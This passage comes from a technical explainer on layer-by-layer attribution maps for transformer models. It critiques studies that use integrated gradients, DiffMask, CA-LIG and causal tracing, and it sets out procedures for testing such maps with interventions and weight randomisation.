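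Layer integrated gradients with a baseline of zero starts with all ten positions at a probability of 10%. As the logits grow, raising the rival's logit lowers the answer's probability for part of the path, and the scores include that effect. They are about +1.44 for the answer, −0.56 for the rival and 0 for the other words. Ramnath and colleagues' scores have no sign, so the rival would look important even though the model was almost certain of the right answer.

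This explanation is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. It would be easy to check in a map of the final hidden states, where the rivals should be negative if the signs are kept, and zero if the map explains the answer's start logit instead of its probability.

The rivals are probably still real candidates. Van Aken and colleagues found that the last layers sometimes separated both the correct answer and other possible answers from the rest of the text. In Ramnath and colleagues' plots of the Super Bowl example, the vectors for "eight" and "four" stayed close together in all twelve layers. The softmax explains why candidates score highly near the output, but what the model has learned determines which words become candidates.

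### What single examples can suggest

*Whatcha lookin' at?* (Arkhangelskaia and Dutta, 2019) had earlier found a similar shift from question to answer, but illustrated it with a single question. The study applied DeepLIFT to the attention values in each layer of a BERT-base model trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. DeepLIFT, a faster approximation of integrated gradients, compares the network's values with those for a reference input and propagates the differences through the network in one backward pass.

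The example question was "when did beyonce start becoming popular?", and the answer was "late 1990s". The maps for the early layers highlighted separator tokens, then punctuation, and those for later layers highlighted words related to the question. "Beyonce" was prominent up to layer 4 and disappeared at layer 5. Question words reappeared in the last layers, and the output map highlighted only the answer.

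The output map had to look like this, because the researchers explained the scores of the predicted start and end words. The early separators resemble the attention sinks described earlier, and a method that scores attention values could easily pick them up. The disappearance of "beyonce" is also hard to interpret, because the main text describes blue as low attention while the appendix describes it as a negative contribution. A blue cell could therefore mark either an unimportant word or one that counted against the answer. Each map also has its own colour scale.

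The larger study only slightly supports the return of the question words. On SQuAD, Ramnath and colleagues found that the question words' share rose from 10.2% at layer 9 to 12.0% at layer 11, a difference of less than a tenth of a word per question.

*CLIFT* (Pal, 2023) used layer conductance to make a map for a model that answers questions about medical records. The words "heart" and "failure" stood out, "heart" apparently from layer 7 upwards and "failure" apparently at every layer. Many other tokens had negative or near-zero scores in the first six layers. If "heart failure" was the answer, we would expect it to stand out in the last layers, and this is not evidence that the answer was right. The twelve models Pal tested had F1 scores of 86% to 92% on their original test set, but only 21% to 30% on new questions about heart disease.

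Pal also plotted the spread of the scores at each layer. For one end of the answer, the range covering the middle half of the scores narrowed with depth to almost nothing. For the other end, the spread hardly changed. The text and captions are inconsistent about which plot shows the start of the answer and which shows the end. If the output being explained is a single logit, the narrowing would be expected in any model, because only one position can affect that logit at the last layer. The model computes both ends in the same way, so the steady spread in the other plot is unexplained.

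### From neighbouring words to the whole sentence

Maps of transfers between positions show a different trend, from local to widespread contributions. Suzuki and colleagues drew one map for each layer of a BERT-base model that had not been fine-tuned for any particular task. For each receiving position, they measured how far the layer's output vector moved when all the input vectors went from zero to their actual values. They then used integrated gradients to divide that distance among the sending positions.

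Suzuki and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a firm's falling revenue. At layer 0, most contributions came from the receiving token itself and its neighbours. Around layer 4, the words "The firm's drop in net" received more from the distant phrase "a decline of 19%", which describes a related fall. From layer 9 to layer 11, contributions were spread more evenly over the sentence. They read this as a progression from phrases to related expressions and then to the whole sentence, but stress that it comes from one example and they did not quantify it.

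Brunner and colleagues measured a growing share of distant tokens, which partly supports this reading. However, their measure traces hidden states back to the input, so some spreading is almost inevitable. Even if each layer moved information by only one position, a word could influence a hidden state twelve positions away after twelve layers.

Suzuki and colleagues' maps each cover a single layer, so accumulation over layers cannot produce the trend in the same way, but it can still affect how the upper maps look. By layer 9, every position holds a mixture, and positions with similar mixtures may make similar contributions. The map could then be even without the layer gathering different information from across the sentence. The baseline could also matter, because these maps start from zero, while Suzuki and colleagues' own comparison favoured the receiving token's vector as the baseline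 for attention.

### Combining layer scores with attention: CA-LIG

The most elaborate of these methods is Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (CA-LIG), which Mersha and Kalita introduced in 2026. It uses attention gradients to combine the scores from different layers into one map:

1. Compute layer integrated gradients at each layer and add up the numbers for each position, which gives a signed score.
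2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight. This shows how much the output would change if that weight changed slightly.
3. Scale the position scores and multiply the attention gradients by them.
4. Average the results over the heads, add the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and scale each row.
5. Multiply the matrices of all the layers, as in rollout.

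With G_b as the attention gradients in layer b and R_b as the scaled position scores, the matrix before row scaling is:

M_b = average over heads of [λ G_b R_b + (1 − λ) R_b] + I

The parameter λ controls how much weight the attention gradients get. Mersha and Kalita used λ = 1 in every experiment, which left only the product of gradients and scores.

This product makes the signs hard to interpret. Mersha and Kalita treat positive values in the final map as support for the class and negative values as opposition. But if a word has a score of −0.5 and an attention gradient is −0.4, their product is +0.2, so two negative values look like support. The formula also leaves out the attention weights, so a connection that the model hardly used can score highly if strengthening it would have changed the output.

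Multiplying by attention gradients and rescaling the rows also removes completeness. The paper describes the final maps as conserving relevance, but lists the conservation as approximate in its comparison table. The printed formula may also contain a notation error, because it multiplies the layers in the opposite order from rollout, which generally gives a different result.

### One sentence behind the rise to layer 12

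Mersha and Kalita base their account of how relevance develops across layers on a single sentence, "This movie was absolutely amazing", and a BERT-base model trained on IMDB reviews. Relevance was low in layers 1 to 4, rose to a peak at layer 8, dipped at layer 10 and reached its highest value at layer 12. They link these stages to grammar, meaning and the final decision, in line with earlier research on BERT.

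The paper does not explain how each layer's scores were reduced to the single value in the plot, so it is unclear what the rising line measures. The scores in each layer were scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, which would remove any change in the total. If the line shows scores from before this scaling, the rise could come from the zero baseline, which gives each layer a different total.

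As supporting evidence, the paper reports that the "classifier contribution", calculated by applying the final classifier to the hidden states at every layer, also peaked at layer 12. Like the logit lens, this method would probably work best near the output, whatever role the earlier layers play.

The concentration of relevance on "absolutely" and "amazing" at layer 12 also needs explaining, because the classifier reads only [CLS]. The paper's notation allows two readings. If the scores belong to the final hidden states, integrated gradients must give every position except [CLS] a score of zero, and any differences between the words would have to come from the attention gradients. If the scores belong to the vectors entering layer 12, the words can still affect the output through that layer's attention.

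### How well CA-LIG did in tests

The only quantitative test on text measured agreement with human annotators. Mersha and Kalita used movie reviews in which annotators had marked the words that justify the label, and calculated how well the top-scoring 5% to 50% of tokens matched those words. CA-LIG did better than the methods it was compared with. This supports its plausibility, but it doesn't show that the model relied on the same words.

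The faithfulness tests used images and a vision transformer. The insertion test started from a blurred image and restored the most important patches first. The deletion test removed patches from the original image in the same order. The table gives the area under the model's confidence curve.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.424 | 0.374 |
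| LRP | 0.448 | 0.437 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.473 | 0.346 |
| LRP with attention gradients | 0.567 | 0.237 |
| CA-LIG | 0.617 | 0.215 |

CA-LIG did best on both tests. The next-best method, which also uses attention gradients, scored much closer to CA-LIG than ordinary integrated gradients did, so the attention gradients may account for much of the improvement. The tests measured the final combined map, so they don't show that the scores at each layer are faithful. These results come from the first version of the paper, which Mersha and Kalita posted in February 2026 and have since revised.

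The examples show how easy it can be to find a plausible explanation for a map after seeing it. In a text labelled "Christian", the words "thief" and "night" received negative scores. Mersha and Kalita say that CA-LIG correctly gave these metaphorical words little weight. But "like a thief in the night" is a phrase from the Bible, so positive scores would have been just as easy to justify.

The paper's argument for a layer-by-layer method is also inconsistent. It claims that researchers typically compute integrated gradients only at the final layer, but its comparison table describes integrated gradients scores as input scores in some rows and final-layer scores in others. The confusion may arise because standard integrated gradients scores the input to explain the final output.

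### Maps of decoders

Suzuki and colleagues leave large decoders to future work, as do Mersha and Kalita. Nguyen's map of a Llama model covers a decoder, but it shows where each token's probability appears, not which positions the output depends on. Its main example is also a single short answer.

Van Aken and colleagues compared BERT with the small version of GPT-2. In GPT-2, the first token lay far from all the others at every layer except the embeddings, the first layer and the last, whether or not it was a question word. They had to hide that token to see any other structure. The pattern resembles the very large activations that Sun and colleagues later traced in Llama and Qwen models.

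With the first token hidden, the last layer of GPT-2 separated the question and the relevant facts from the other text, as BERT did. But in the example, it did not separate the answer, "cats", from the rest of its sentence, and it also picked out an irrelevant sentence with a similar meaning. The BERT pattern of a bright answer in the last layers may therefore not carry over to decoders, even on the same task.

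### Patterns that do not depend on what the model learned

Several patterns recur across these studies, but each could arise even if the layers did not have the roles that researchers assign to them.

| Pattern | Reported by | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is brightest near the output | Ramnath and colleagues, Arkhangelskaia and Dutta | The model computes the output from these positions |
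| Possible wrong answers become brighter | Ramnath and colleagues | The softmax compares all candidates, and vector lengths hide minus signs |
| Question words fade | Ramnath and colleagues, Arkhangelskaia and Dutta | Attention copies their information to other positions |
| Separators or the first token stand out | Arkhangelskaia and Dutta, van Aken and colleagues | Attention sinks and very large activations, which appear for almost any text |
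| Contributions spread over the sentence | Suzuki and colleagues | Positions in the upper layers already hold similar mixtures |
| Relevance rises towards the last layer | Mersha and Kalita | The baseline has a different effect at each layer |

The first cause certainly operates at the last layer if the map explains the logit of the answer's start or end. All the credit at that layer would go to the position being explained even if the model's weights were random. The other causes may also contribute, but how much each one does is unknown.

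To find out what training adds to the information in hidden states, Van Aken and colleagues compared models that differed only in their training. Training on question answering hardly changed how well their classifiers could recognise names or relations between entities. But from layer 5 upwards, the model trained on SQuAD encoded the type of question better than the original BERT did. A model trained on bAbI, a set of artificial puzzles that can be solved without knowing the question type, lost some of this information. Since all three models have the same architecture, these differences must come from training.

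The attribution studies do not make such a comparison with an untrained or differently trained model. Ramnath and colleagues used two datasets, but both of their models mark a span in a passage, so a trend that appears in both could still come from their shared readout.

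## Testing a per-layer map

A map can look convincing for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. Researchers test it by changing something inside the model and checking whether the output responds as the scores predict. The change has to match what the map is meant to measure.

### Matching the test to the question

A map of type (a) scores hidden states, so the direct test is to replace a hidden state, rerun the layers above it and measure the change in the output. Deleting the input word at that position tests a different claim. In the "not good" model, the position "not" scores zero after layer 1. Setting that hidden state to zero leaves the output at −2, which confirms the score. Deleting the word "not" from the input raises the output to 1, so someone who ran only this test would wrongly reject the map.

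| Question | What to change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| (a) How much does the output depend on this hidden state? | The hidden state at that position and layer | The chosen output |
| (b) How much of this input token is in a given later hidden state? | The input token | The later hidden state |
| (c) How much does one layer move between positions? | The transfer within that layer, as in Value Zeroing | The receiving hidden state |
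| (d) How much of the prediction appears at this layer? | The layer's update to the running sum | The prediction |

The test for (d) is the least clean. Removing a layer, as Nguyen proposes for IG-Lens, also changes what the later layers compute.

Many published tests delete input tokens. Jantsch and colleagues, for instance, set the embeddings of the top-scoring tokens to zero. This test suits their comparison, which scores input tokens, but it could not confirm the sixth column of a type (a) map.

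### Deletion and insertion curves

To test a whole column of a type (a) map, you can replace its hidden states in order of their scores:

1. Run the model on the text and store the hidden states after layer l.
2. Choose a replacement vector for each position.
3. Rank the positions by their scores in that column, from the most positive to the most negative.
4. For the deletion curve, replace the top-ranked state, run the layers above and record the output. Then replace the top two, the top three and so on, until none of the original states is left.
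5. For the insertion curve, start with every state replaced and restore the originals in the same order.
6. Repeat both curves with several random orders.

If the ranking is good, the output falls faster during deletion and rises faster during insertion than it does with the random orders. The area under each curve summarizes that curve as one number.

In the "not good" model, the output is negative, so the state with the most negative score is replaced first. After layer 1, that is the state at "good". Replacing it with zeros changes the output from −2 to 0, where it stays as the other states are replaced. If you instead ranked the positions by the importance of their words and put "not" first, the output would stay at −2 for one step before reaching 0.

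These curves allow comparisons between methods within a layer, but not between layers. In the last column of a [CLS] classifier's map, any method that ranks [CLS] first gets a perfect curve, no matter how well it ranks the other positions.

### What to put in place of a hidden state

The result also depends on the value that replaces the state. After layer 1 of the "not good" model, the state at "good" is −2. Replacing it with zero changes the output by 2. Replacing it with 1, the state at "good" in a sentence without "not", changes the output by 3. Both results are correct, but they are relative to different baselines.

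Zeros are the easiest replacement for a hidden state, but *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) points out that using them assumes a zero vector carries no information. The average hidden state at the same layer over many texts is closer to what the model normally computes. But averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a short vector, which may not resemble the state for any real text.

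A hidden state from another text is at least a vector that the model has produced. If all the replacements come from one text x′ with the same number of tokens, replacing every state gives exactly F(x′), so both ends of the curve are ordinary outputs. At the points in between, the upper layers receive some states from each text, a combination that no single text might ever produce. A fall in the output could therefore mean that the replaced state mattered, or that the upper layers process the mixture poorly.

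Random orders are a partial safeguard because they also create unnatural mixtures. Repeating the test with a second kind of replacement also helps. For example, a test that replaces states with zeros may favour a method that integrates from zero.

Testing the first position in a decoder requires extra care because it often acts as an attention sink. Replacing its state with zeros could disrupt many attention heads regardless of the text. Swapping in the state from another text changes nothing at that position if both texts begin with the same token.

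Geiger and colleagues use replacement for a stricter test, predicting what the new output will be and not just that it will change. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and you think that one hidden state holds the sum of the first two. You run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace that state with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6. The output will be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if you are right, but 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if the state holds only the first number. An importance score could be equally high in both cases.

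### Words that the model used but could do without

Deletion tests can also mislead when a word is useful but not essential. De Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a network that predicts whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. Exact erasure searches for the smallest part of the input that keeps the prediction the same, and leaves only a single 8. But the network is right on more than 99% of test sequences, which would be impossible without counting both digits.

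Erasure can suffer from hindsight bias. Once you know the answer, you can drop most of the input without changing the prediction, but that doesn't mean the model ignored what you dropped. In a question-answering example, erasure kept little besides the answer and discarded even the question, because a model that sees only the answer span will select it.

Their method, DiffMask, tries to avoid hindsight by using only what the model has computed up to a given layer:

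1. A small classifier at each layer reads the hidden states there and predicts which input tokens to keep. A token stays dropped once the classifier at any layer up to l has dropped it.
2. DiffMask replaces the dropped tokens with a learned baseline vector and reruns the model.
3. Training pushes the classifiers to drop as many tokens as possible while keeping the output close to the original.
4. After training, a token's score is the expected rate at which the classifiers keep it.

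Because the classifiers are trained on the whole dataset, they cannot be fitted to a subset that happens to work for one text. A second version of DiffMask replaces hidden states at a given layer, instead of input tokens, with a baseline learned for that layer. It then reruns only the layers above, so it tests claims of type (a).

### A task with a known answer

De Cao and colleagues used the digit-counting task to compare methods against the truth. Their network was a feed-forward layer followed by a small recurrent network, not a transformer. The feed-forward layer combined each digit separately with the two digits in the query, and the recurrent network then read the results one step at a time. The feed-forward layer could not count because it saw only one digit of the sequence at a time. Its hidden states formed clearly separate groups for digits in the query and digits not in it.

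De Cao and colleagues concluded that the first layer filters the digits and the recurrent network counts them. The correct attribution therefore divides the credit equally among all the hidden states for the two digits in the query. The table shows how far each method was from this answer.

| Method | Jensen-Shannon divergence from the correct attribution |
|---|---|
| Exact erasure | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
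| Guan et al. (2019), adds noise | 0.24 |
| Schulz et al. (2020), adds noise | 0.18 |
| DiffMask | 0.00 |

These values use natural logarithms, so the maximum is 0.69. On the scale from 0 to 1 used earlier, 0.27 would be about 0.39.

DiffMask also showed the filtering when it scored the input digits. It could not drop any digit using the embeddings alone, because they do not show which digits are in the query, but it dropped every digit that was not in the query when it used the feed-forward layer's output.

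The result strongly demonstrates hindsight bias but is only weak evidence about transformers, because each hidden state in the first layer depends on one digit and the query, so the positions do not mix. The definition of the correct answer also suits DiffMask, which estimates whether the network needs a state. A signed method could reasonably give 8s and 1s opposite scores, since they push the answer in opposite directions.

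Researchers have no correct attribution to compare with for large language models, so they rely on deletion tests like those of Jantsch and colleagues. Even a dataset with a known rule doesn't provide one, because a model may reach the right labels in another way. Geiger and colleagues' sentence pairs get their labels from an explicit algorithm, but the researchers still had to swap hidden states to find out whether BERT followed similar steps. BERT labelled 88% of the pairs correctly but followed similar steps only partly.

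A small model whose weights you set by hand, such as the "not good" model, gives you exact answers to test against, which helps you find errors in the code. Passing such a test does not guarantee good scores on a real model.

### DiffMask on BERT

De Cao and colleagues then applied DiffMask to a BERT-base model trained on SST. The model's F1 score was 37.9% without masking, 38.3% with 46.3% of the input tokens masked, and 38.9% with 67.6% of the hidden states masked. The model therefore did not need what DiffMask removed to maintain its performance.

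The results for special tokens show why the test must match the question. [CLS] and [SEP] could be dropped as inputs, but they were the most important positions when tested as hidden states. The model can do without the original markers, probably because later layers can infer them, but it collects information from the sentence at those positions.

The last column is again a check with a known answer. DiffMask gave the final [CLS] state the highest score in 99% of validation examples, compared with 71% for the method of Schulz et al.

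The question-answering model was a 24-layer BERT-large trained on SQuAD. In one example, the question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The passage mentions both Stanford University, the correct answer, and the Santa Clara Marriott, where the team stayed. DiffMask took 13 to 16 layers to drop the hotel. This range comes from a single example, but other results suggest that the model retains several candidate answers through many layers. When the model answered incorrectly, DiffMask still kept the tokens of the correct answer about 60% of the time.

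Across the validation set, DiffMask kept words from the question up to higher layers than words from the passage. Ramnath and colleagues found a falling share of question words, but they counted passage words that also occur in the question and left out the question itself, so their result need not contradict this one. DiffMask could drop more than half of the hidden states after layer 9, and the number of unnecessary states rose steeply around layers 13 and 14.

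De Cao and colleagues describe such results as showing what the model "knows" at each layer. More precisely, the results show what a small trained classifier can predict from the hidden states. BERT may not use the information the classifier uses to ignore the hotel at layer 16, or it may have stopped using the hotel earlier in a way the classifier could not detect.

The learned baseline, the vector that replaces masked hidden states, is another possible weakness. When De Cao and colleagues trained DiffMask on one example at a time, it masked every hidden state at every layer, because the baseline had adapted to that example and could produce the right output by itself. The baseline should therefore never be fitted to the text under test.

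### Activation patching as a map

Activation patching can produce a per-layer map of its own. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a version called causal tracing to study how decoders recall facts. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the expected next word is "Seattle". The method uses three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers store every hidden state.
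2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean hidden state and let the later layers continue from there.

The cell's score, called the indirect effect, is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Repeating the third run for every position and layer fills the grid.

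Meng and colleagues averaged these grids over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer decoder, completed correctly. The correct word had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted one. Restoring a single hidden state at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the difference. The peak was at layer 15 (the sixteenth layer, since the paper counts from 0).

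The grid also had a bright area at the last token of the prompt, near the output. Meng and colleagues call this unsurprising, because the model computes its prediction from the final state at that token, and restoring that state must restore the whole output. The bright area at the end of the subject was the new finding, because the model does not compute its prediction directly from the states there.

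They then restored the outputs of either the feed-forward networks or attention alone. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

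Some cases differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive position was "Windows", not the last word of the name. The noise also has to be strong enough. With a third of the usual standard deviation, the clean and corrupted runs were too similar for the traces to show much.

Meng and colleagues also drew integrated-gradients maps for some of the same prompts. They consider causal tracing more informative because these maps were scattered and did not highlight the last subject token. But the maps plotted vector lengths, which lose the sign and can add up noise. The two methods also measure changes from different starting points, so their disagreement does not show which one is wrong.

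Causal tracing measures whether restoring a state is enough to bring back the answer when the subject is corrupted. Replacing a state in the clean run measures whether the state is necessary for the answer. A thorough test includes both experiments because their results can differ. If two positions hold the same information, restoring either one may bring back the answer, while replacing only one may change nothing.

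Patching also takes far more computation than gradients. For a ten-token prompt, a map of GPT-2 XL has 480 cells after the embeddings. Meng and colleagues repeated each text with ten samples of noise, which would require 4,800 restoration runs for one map.

### Whether a trace shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by editing the model. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one feed-forward network so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked well in middle layers, which seemed to confirm the map.

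Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the trace for a fact predicts where editing that fact will work. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer decoder with 6 billion parameters. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers.

They also measured how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% and the tracing effect alone 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to layer choice raised the total only to 94.8%.

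A ceiling effect may explain part of this. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation between facts for the trace to explain. But that can't be the whole reason, because Hase and colleagues found similar results with other measures of success and with three other editing methods: MEMIT, which spreads ROME's change over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five, with a limit on how far the weights could move. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location should help. Across all these experiments, the trace explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

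The relationship was strongest in a task called Fact Forcing, where the edited model must give the correct answer despite noise in the subject. This is the same situation as in causal tracing, but the trace still added only about 3%.

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where hidden states carry information, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer, so they do not conclude that the traces are wrong. An edit in one layer may override what several other layers contribute. Whether an edit succeeds is therefore poor evidence for or against a heatmap. Their experiments covered short English prompts and two models of up to 6 billion parameters, so other kinds of knowledge could behave differently.

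Later results are mixed:

- *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that supports Hase and colleagues on more models, and proposes choosing the editing layer from gradients instead.
- *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. It gives only a few such examples.
- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Tracing and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers in LLaDA, but only 0.33 in Dream.
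- *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects also gave better edits.
- *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers. Tracing did better on four of five measures, but by less than half a point on three of them.

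The positive results do not necessarily contradict Hase and colleagues, because the LLaDA correlation compares layers, whereas theirs compares facts within a layer. Middle layers could be the best place to edit on average even if the trace for one fact does not show where to edit that fact. Researchers still use average traces to choose which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used one to select layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but it also measured how well editing worked in eight candidate ranges, which is a more reliable way to choose.

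### Randomising the weights

To tell whether a pattern comes from training or from the architecture, you need a second model with the same structure but different weights, because interventions on one model cannot separate the two. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, proposed randomising a trained model's weights and checking whether the explanation changes. For example, the gradient of the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so new weights must give new scores.

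The randomisation check has two versions. Cascading randomisation starts at the output and works down, so more of the model is random at each step. The other version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest unchanged. In both, the researcher compares the new map with the original, often using rank correlation.

Some methods do badly when tested on image classifiers with randomized weights. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reports that maps from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, stayed similar even after the whole network was randomized. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized. Such maps may show the structure of the input more than how the model uses it.

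Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomised. It also suggests that random weights can make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A poor map could then pass just because it became noisier. The textbook therefore treats the check as a necessary condition only. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes too far when it takes low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its maps highlight what the model sees.

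For a per-layer map, the expected result depends on the question and on which layers are random:

| Weights randomised | Column l of a type (a) map | Column l of a type (b) map |
|---|---|---|
| Only above layer l | Should change, unless the readout fixes the pattern | Must stay the same |
| Only in layer l or below | Usually changes, because the hidden states do | Should change |

A type (b) map describes how the hidden states formed, so the layers above cannot affect it. If rollout at layer 4 changes when only layer 9 is randomized, the code has an error. In the last column of a type (a) map for a [CLS] classifier, all the credit goes to [CLS] whatever the weights. That column's pattern therefore stays the same after randomization because of the architecture, not because of a fault in the method.

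The same control can test a published trend, such as the rising share of answer words in a question-answering model. Researchers can run the method on several random models with the same texts, explaining the same output position each time because a random model would choose a different answer. They can then plot the average for the random models beside the result for the trained one. If the share rises equally in both, the trend is not evidence of anything the model learned.

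Random weights also remove the effects of general pre-training, probably including attention sinks. To find out what training on a particular task added, it is better to compare the model with the pre-trained model plus a new readout, or with a model trained on the same texts with shuffled labels. The second option, which the textbook describes as label randomisation, requires training another model but keeps the effects of general language training.

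### A testing procedure

For a type (a) map, these checks can be combined as follows:

1. **State the question.** Write down the output, the layer, the baseline and what a bright cell is supposed to mean. Decide in advance what result would count against the map.
2. **Compute two methods.** They should answer the same question but rely on different approximations, such as layer integrated gradients and LRP. Use the same output and the same way of reducing each cell to a number. Check the column totals and, if the model has one readout position, the last column.
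3. **Run the random-weight control.** Use several random models and the same texts. Treat any pattern that also appears in them as a product of the architecture or the method.
4. **Intervene on the brightest and dimmest cells.** In each column of interest, replace the hidden states with the highest and lowest absolute scores, along with a few chosen at random. Do this on many texts and with at least two kinds of replacement. The dimmest cells matter because a map can be right about its bright cells and still miss states on which the output depends. Replace some cells in groups as well, in case several positions hold the same information.
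5. **Report disagreement.** Give the results for both methods and both replacements, including texts on which they conflict. If a cell is bright under one method and dim under the other, report the effect of replacing it.

When a gradient score and an intervention disagree, the disagreement may itself be informative. Both can be accurate, because the gradient measures the effect of small changes and the intervention measures the effect of a large one, as with positions that get almost no attention in the last layer. The caption should state which of these effects the map is meant to show.
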